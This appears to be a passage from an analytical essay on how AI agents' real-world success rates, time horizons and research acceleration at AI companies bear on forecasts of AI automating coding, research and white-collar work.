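The gap is 2.4 log-odds units. If the difference between two job families has a standard deviation of about 0.34, as the ratings of written work in many occupations suggested, a gap this large should almost never occur. Under the illustrative value of 2, it would be unremarkable. Differences in task length may explain part of the gap. With METR's *β* of 0.6, the two rates would differ by this much if serving tasks took about 16 times as long, such as a full day instead of half an hour.

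Both tasks are part of AI research at one company, and the agents did worse at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs. Faults in a training run usually leave traces in logs and charts, where an agent can look for known patterns. Serving code has to be fast, give correct answers and work across many machines, and some of its faults may appear only under heavy load. A forecaster who knew that AI was good at coding and expected it to be worse at monitoring would have ranked the two tasks wrongly.

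News reports made the result sound worse than it was. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents stumble on core software engineering, and a summary of the article said they fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That 75% includes tasks the agents completed with some help. Inference code is also a specialised part of software engineering, so the figure doesn't measure how agents perform on the rest of it. And 79% is not obviously a good result in monitoring, where one missed fault can waste days of computing.

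In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of AI chips within a few years. He thinks leading researchers at AI companies believe AI will soon be better than they are at their own jobs because they see enormous gains in engineering and infrastructure. He agrees that those gains will make experiments far easier, but doubts that they will make the models dramatically different in nature.

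OpenAI's interviews with its researchers partly support him. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are recollections about two models, but they make it risky to assume that agents will stay limited to engineering.

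### How delegation changes the success rate

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they choose harder ones as agents improve. The overall success rate can therefore fall while the agents get better. Suppose that in March an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers give it 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Its overall success rate is 78%. By October it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, so researchers give it 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and its overall rate drops to 65%.

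The opposite can also happen. If an agent succeeds at 90% of one half of a researcher's tasks and 10% of the other half, it will succeed at 50% of them when the researcher delegates everything. Once the researcher learns to do the second half without the agent, the same agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks it is given.

OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegated could affect its figures. Its September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which suggests that the overall success rate understates progress. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task can be routine or difficult, so the tasks within each group could still have become easier or harder. Running October's agents on the requests from March would better separate improvements in the agents from improvements in how researchers delegate.

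The rates, including the 46% success rate, also cover only the tasks researchers handed to agents, which included very little planning. For its September report, OpenAI classified agents' output under a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of agents' output.

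Anthropic uses a measure that depends less on what people delegate. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

This differs from OpenAI's measure mainly in its denominator. If a researcher has ten equally long tasks and delegates four to AI, which completes two, the success rate on delegated tasks is 50%, but AI has done 20% of the work. The 20% figure is more useful for judging how much of a job AI has taken over, while the 50% figure helps someone decide whether to delegate the next task.

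### Naam's comparison with METR's scale

Naam published his comparison with METR's time horizons three days after OpenAI's November report. He had already written *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay sceptical of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. He now argues that forecasters built their charts without data on real work and should revise them now that such data exist.

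Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon, then divides it by the length of task that agents inside a company complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI he uses the November report, and for Google he uses the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes the model and its test results.

His ratios also reveal the internal horizons. The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's agents would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's one of about 9. The ratios of 33 and 41 come from matching the models instead of using the best available, and if the internal figures are the same, they imply these horizons:

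| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon at 80% success | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Converted horizon, matched models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio, matched models | 33 | 41 |
| Converted horizon, best models on September 1 | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Ratio, best models | 133 | 177 |

The 12-minute and 9-minute horizons are similar, which suggests that short horizons aren't peculiar to one company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with this. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

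OpenAI's published rates give a similar figure. METR's curve, fitted to October's success rates of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This assumes typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of each range's endpoints. The 80% horizon is a long extrapolation, because both success rates are far below 80%.

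The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, or one doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Naam emphasises the slow growth at 80%, but growth at 50% was only a little slower than METR's doubling every four months.

The two horizons have moved apart because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The slope *β* fell from about 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October, as agents improved more on the longer tasks. With a flatter curve, agents reach 80% success only on much shorter tasks. Using 80% also widens the gap with METR's scale. METR's usual slope implies that a converted horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 33 hours at 50%, which would make the ratio for OpenAI at 50% about 15.

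### Replies to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If METR's horizon doubles three times a year, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so the index would have to be wrong by about 24 points, or more than a year and a half of progress, to explain it. The uncertainty for a single model is much smaller. Epoch AI's 90% interval is about five points wide for OpenAI's o1-mini and about three for o3.

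A more serious problem is that the conversion goes beyond METR's reliable range, which ends at a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours at 80%. Dividing 3.2 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes still gives 16, so errors in the conversion could account for half of the ratio but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, recover a deleted file, or make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, but records of use still include them. They distort horizon estimates most at high success rates. If 20% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the possible ones to reach 80%, so even an excellent agent could have an 80% horizon close to zero.

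If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, October's success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes, twice the 16 minutes calculated above. That would halve Naam's ratio. But impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if there were implausibly many of them. Agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. For that to be 80% of the possible ones, 56% of the tasks would have to be impossible. Researchers would be unlikely to spend as much on agents as they do if more than half of their longer requests were impossible.

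The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could partly explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's staff with the best models available from any company, but it does little to explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's staff with its own models. Even a large Anthropic lead would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much less in OpenAI's offices than expected from their converted horizons.

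How far Naam's conclusion extends depends partly on Anthropic, which he complains hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. In an assessment from November 5, METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could take over its own improvement within about a year. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's data should count against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's and a near doubling of progress at one company ought to be visible at the other.

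That argument depends on the companies using their agents in similar ways. METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment either, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can't currently tell whether the two companies differ or only their measurements do.

A difference in how OpenAI and METR measure human time may matter more than any of the three objections. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a job that OpenAI counts as 12 minutes would count as between one and three and a half hours on METR's scale. This difference alone would reduce Naam's figure of 33 to between 2 and 7.

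So the ratio is a poor measure of how much METR overstates ability, since much of it could come from units, impossible tasks and the conversion. But his practical conclusion still holds. A manager wants to know how long a job would take her own staff, and some of her requests are vague or impossible. If she relied on a chart showing a six-hour horizon at 80% and gave agents tasks that would take her staff six hours, OpenAI's experience suggests that the agents would finish about a third of them unaided.

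### Agent hours and research output

Companies also publish figures for how much they use AI, which people often read as measures of how much work it does. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Fortune (2026) described this as "more than three days of research output". But an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* made the same point and added that OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise in experiments came from agents.

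By October the figure was 5.7 agent-days per researcher. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. OpenAI attributes such increases partly to heavier use and partly to more expensive models and changes in how the models behave.

Code volume has a similar problem. Grendel1209 reads OpenAI's charts as showing that code changed per contributor rose roughly eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code with its Mythos model, but METR (2026) comments that such figures are difficult to translate into research productivity. If chips limit the number of experiments, writing the code faster won't produce many more, as Amdahl's law would predict. The number of experiments doesn't measure progress either, since agents might help researchers choose better ones.

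OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. Taken literally, this answer implies that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. However, the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

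Better evidence of automation comes from a task that people stopped doing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal channel for technical questions also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over those questions. Researchers with a broken experiment had every reason to go wherever they got a working answer. The team that stopped its sessions moved on to other improvements to the systems, so AI had automated one of its tasks but not the rest of its job.

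The available evidence on automating whole jobs is mostly opinion. METR cites a survey from the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Of the 18 respondents, 4 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the software around it.

### Use outside software

Good records are scarce outside AI companies' research departments. OpenAI (2026) analysed a random sample of anonymised ChatGPT conversations and estimated that weekly messages about advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025. By January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were discussing these topics, sending about six or seven messages each. The figures show that many people find ChatGPT worth consulting about difficult technical subjects, but they don't include a success rate. Some of the increase may also reflect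 growth in ChatGPT's total use.

Even within OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents grew faster than other teams' use. Everyone there presumably has easy access to the company's models, so access probably isn't the main reason. The agents may be worse at the other teams' work, or those teams may have fewer tasks that suit a coding agent.

Surveys of the wider economy show the same unevenness. Census Bureau figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit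 was unchanged at 37%.

Whether a business uses AI depends on how long it takes to request and check the work, as well as on what AI can do, so the Census figures are not simply a ranking of AI's abilities. For example, a worker might give an agent a task that takes three hours by hand and that the agent completes 46% of the time. When the agent fails, she does the task herself. If requesting and checking the work takes 20 minutes, she spends 117 minutes on average and saves about an hour. If it takes 100 minutes, she spends 197 minutes on average, 17 more than if she had done the task by hand.

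The break-even point is 83 minutes of asking and checking, which is 46% of three hours. A programmer with a good set of tests will usually need much less time than that. A lawyer who has to read every clause of a lease may need more, and it would then be sensible for her not to use an equally capable agent, mainly because leases take so long to check.

Low use can also have causes even less related to ability. The records an agent needs may be on paper or in a system it can't open, a regulator may require a named person to sign the work, or staff at a small firm may not have had time to try an agent. Some of these obstacles disappear quickly once a product deals with them, so adoption in a sector where it was low in 2026 could rise faster than past figures suggest. The obstacles are also a reason to expect delays, because better models alone don't put a firm's old records online.

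High use is weak evidence of automation because AI can be worth using on tasks it usually fails. If asking and checking take 20 minutes, the agent in the example is worth using on every three-hour task, although it fails more than half the time. All of an office's staff could use AI daily while people still finish most of the work. Gallup's figures also include both people who ask a chatbot to reword an email a few times a year and people who delegate whole projects.

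McKinsey's flat profit figure is no better as a measure of ability. Competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, and a company may put the saved time into more documentation or into the AI itself. The figure is also the share of companies that report any effect on profit, so it could stay at 37% even if the effect on those companies doubled.

It would be more informative to track a fixed set of ordinary office tasks, record who did each part, and have someone judge the finished work without knowing whether AI had helped. OpenAI's figures for AI research come fairly close to this, although the choice of tasks changes. An accountancy firm could collect the same kind of data by logging its reconciliations each month, how many an agent completed, and how often an accountant had to step in.

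## Forecasts based on coding progress and their record

Few employers keep logs like that, so forecasters mostly work from software measurements. Some extend a trend in software and apply the result to work in general. Others argue that automating coding will speed up AI research, which will then produce systems that can do everything else.

### Reading a software trend as a date for general AI

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive within about three years if the current trend continues. AGI usually means AI that can do practically any mental work as well as people can. The forecast is based on METR's revised data, in which the time horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. The essay acknowledges that METR measures only coding, so it checks the trend against the Epoch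 Capabilities Index, whose rise also sped up in 2024.

This check adds less than it seems to, because the index also draws heavily on programming and mathematics. At the same pace, models would have a six-month horizon by early 2028, but nobody has measured what horizon on software tasks corresponds to competence in another field, such as accountancy. In a footnote, the essay makes the indirect argument instead, with a guess that a six-month horizon would let AI companies double the pace of their own research.

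The same trend can support a more modest forecast. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask whether companies will start building their own software instead of buying it. They find that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023 and project this forward, but they call the result an extrapolation and look for separate evidence that customers are switching. They cite a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Yet purchased software's share of American investment rose. So even within software, a forecaster who inferred market change directly from coding ability would probably have predicted too much change too soon.

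### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known indirect forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence, both in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since built a model that it updates as new data arrive. The model's main stages depend less and less on coding data:

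| Stage | Definition | Main evidence | Main judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | METR's time horizons; since August 2026 also coding speed-ups and revenue | What horizon is long enough, and whether doublings will get shorter |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Estimates of how much AI already speeds up research | How quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments |
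| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | The model's simulation of what automated research achieves | Whether better research produces ability in every field |

At the first stage, the model uses time horizons to set the effective compute an automated coder would need. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it grows when a company buys chips or finds better methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

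The required horizon has a large effect on the forecast date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements had persuaded him that horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at 4 months per doubling this judgment alone brought the date forward by around six months.

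Cotra suggests that a much shorter horizon might be enough. Hardly any single software task takes a year in the way that fixing a bug takes an hour, because people divide long projects into pieces and share them out. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might plan a project of any size while others did the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might take two months. But if 80 hours were enough, instead of a working year of about 2,000 hours, the automated coder would arrive 4.6 doublings sooner, or more than a year and a half at Kokotajlo's pace.

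The shape of the trend matters about as much. When Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), the best model had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes nearly 11 doublings, which would last until late 2029 at four months each. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 therefore depends partly on the doubling time getting shorter.

In August the group added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and now prefers it to time horizons. The model extrapolates the uplift minus one, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling. Using uplift avoids the need to choose a horizon, but much of the evidence on it comes from staff estimates, which may be as unreliable as those of the developers in METR's trial.

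### Erdil and Barnett's objection

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, and that this broad automation will matter more to the economy than automating research.

Part of their argument is that a company with capable AI could earn far more by automating ordinary work than by automating research and development (R&D). They estimate that R&D accounts for only about a fifth of American labour productivity growth since 1988. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

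They also think research requires a wider range of skills than people assume. They list 14 important tasks of a medical scientist and judge that six of them, including just one of the top five, need only language, logic or mathematics. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too.

Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, though, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and can have an agent run their experiments. The point about skills is a better reply to someone who expects AI to transform medicine first than to someone who expects it to start with AI research.

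Erdil and Barnett's argument about bottlenecks applies directly to AI research. A company with much faster researchers and the same number of chips may have more ideas than it can test. They accept that AI might well keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips if research effort were all that mattered, but they consider this unlikely because experiments matter too. They add that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades without any dramatic acceleration.

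### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That last observation no longer holds if AI has now accelerated research at a leading company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating whether it has. They read internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration, which compares progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with progress over the previous 19 months.

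The 95% interval around that figure covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's objection that scales of AI ability don't have equal units. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Most of METR's team still concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

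METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. In the indirect argument, this is how coding ability helps research. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

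Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the withheld material. Readers would need these to decide whether Erdil and Barnett are right about experiments. METR did report seeing no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

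Anthropic's publications had suggested a slower pace. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

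The assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence that this research will produce AI able to do other work. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's progress on such tasks could be twice as fast without its models getting better at management or care work any sooner.

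### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a larger speed-up for researchers. Effective compute grows partly because companies use more training compute, and AI hasn't sped up that part of the growth. If training compute normally accounts for a third to a half of the growth, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual for overall progress to double. With a share of one third, the calculation is (2 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 2.5.

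Researchers are also only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that their labour and the computing power for experiments matter about equally, with algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of progress would then require researchers to work nine times as fast. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out and for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra very roughly estimates that they would need to work 10 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

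Cotra's square root is where Erdil and Barnett would disagree. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments, although at a growing cost. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

progress = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

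*L* is the speed of the researchers and *E* the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 before AI helps, and σ is the elasticity. With *E* held at 1, the researchers need these speed-ups:

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Researcher speed-up needed if σ = 1 | Researcher speed-up needed if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 5.4 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 12 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 26 times |
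| 4 times | 16 times | about 200 times |

With an elasticity of 0.7, algorithmic progress could never become more than about five times as fast, however good the AI researchers were. Overall progress could then reach at most about 3 to 3.7 times its old pace, unless the company also got more computing power for experiments. METR's finding of a doubling is compatible with both views, since the table's columns differ only moderately at that level. The disagreement is about whether progress can rise from 2 times the old pace to 10 times, and manufacturing data can't settle that for AI research.

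### The November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about AI progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

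Several methods give dates in or near 2027. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Staff estimates of their own speed-up give mid-2028. The methods share evidence, much of it from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

The group also kept its existing model and selected only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. These gave a median of February 2027. But such histories were very unlikely under the model, and in most of them AI was already unusually good at choosing experiments by September 2026. If the model was wrong about how coding ability turns into faster research, selecting its most extreme runs doesn't correct the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but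 reached no strong conclusions.

The result also depends heavily on METR's main estimate. If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so he would be roughly right in that case.

### Predictions that have come due

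Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years is a classic overreach. He published it again in a 1965 book, when programs could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, and even counting from then, it had clearly failed by 1985. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer didn't beat the reigning champion until 1997. People could follow the progress of chess programs and revise that date, whereas they had no comparable way to measure progress toward automating all human work.

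Recent forecasts about software have missed by much less, and in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress in 2025. If they had been right, the best models might have had an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and a model passed eight hours only about six months later.

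*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Even before the revision, averaging the predictions individually instead of by category gave 75%, so the grade depends on how the predictions are combined.

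The group used the 65% figure to redate the scenario, which places the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after its publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 moves the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Dividing by 0.75 moves it to between about August 2027 and December 2028. In November, however, the group found that AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right if the scenario overestimated progress on its other measures and underestimated how much the resulting AI would help researchers.

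Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too low. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a 50% software horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. The model succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. By March 5, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

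Cotra started from the trend since 2019, which was a little less than two doublings a year, and adjusted it upwards because progress might have accelerated. If she had instead started from the model with a five-hour time horizon released in late November and assumed a doubling time of four months, she would have forecast nearly 50 hours. Her error came mainly from her choice of which years to extrapolate from. METR can't reliably measure horizons this long, so her forecast can no longer be scored exactly.

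The essay that predicted AGI within about three years also predicted that the software trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning as quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic are so far evidence against a slowdown, although they come from a different measure. After a slower 2025, several careful forecasters seem to have underestimated progress in 2026.

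### Sceptical predictions

Sceptics have an uneven record too, and their claims are often harder to check. A February 2026 headline that AI isn't coming for every white-collar job, "at least not yet", included no date by which the claim could be tested. Mitchell's grouping of GPT-3 with Deep Blue was closer to a prediction, and it turned out to be a mistake.

The acceleration in mathematics and the success of Microsoft's diagnostic system show that AI's advanced abilities have not stayed confined to code, but they do little to weaken the more careful claim that AI will advance fastest where answers are easy to check.

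The past year's evidence on the careful claim is mixed. Workers rated newer models higher in nearly every field, which counts against the idea that progress requires an automatic check. But the models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, as we would expect if the claim were true.

Erdil and Barnett's forecast that AI will take over ordinary jobs before research is still open, because AI hasn't fully taken over research or a large share of other jobs. The early evidence is somewhat against it. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work, while only about a quarter of American businesses used AI at all. However, Anthropic's researchers build the tools and have strong reasons to adopt them first, so the difference may be due as much to their access to AI as to what AI can do.

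### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The dates of most forecasts of general automation haven't arrived, and some forecasts will be hard to score when they do. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its coding AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer. Chan and colleagues propose tracking data companies can record, such as how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to computing instead of staff. They want these figures because existing benchmarks provide little information about choosing research ideas.

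It is also hard to judge probabilistic forecasts by a single event. Suppose one forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and another gives 35%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by less than two to one (0.65/0.35). Many smaller forecasts would provide much better evidence of whose method works. If one forecaster gave 65% to each of ten independent events, the other gave 35%, and seven of them happened, the evidence would favour the first by about 12 to one.

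Epoch AI has published some forecasts about individual tasks. One of its writers chose tasks from his own job and estimated the probability that AI would, by certain dates, complete each one well enough for him to use the result. One task is to reproduce the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. He stresses that AI could complete all the tasks without him losing his job. Lawyers, accountants and managers could score similar forecasts about leases, reconciliations or staff rotas within a few years, without waiting to find out whether AI had replaced them.
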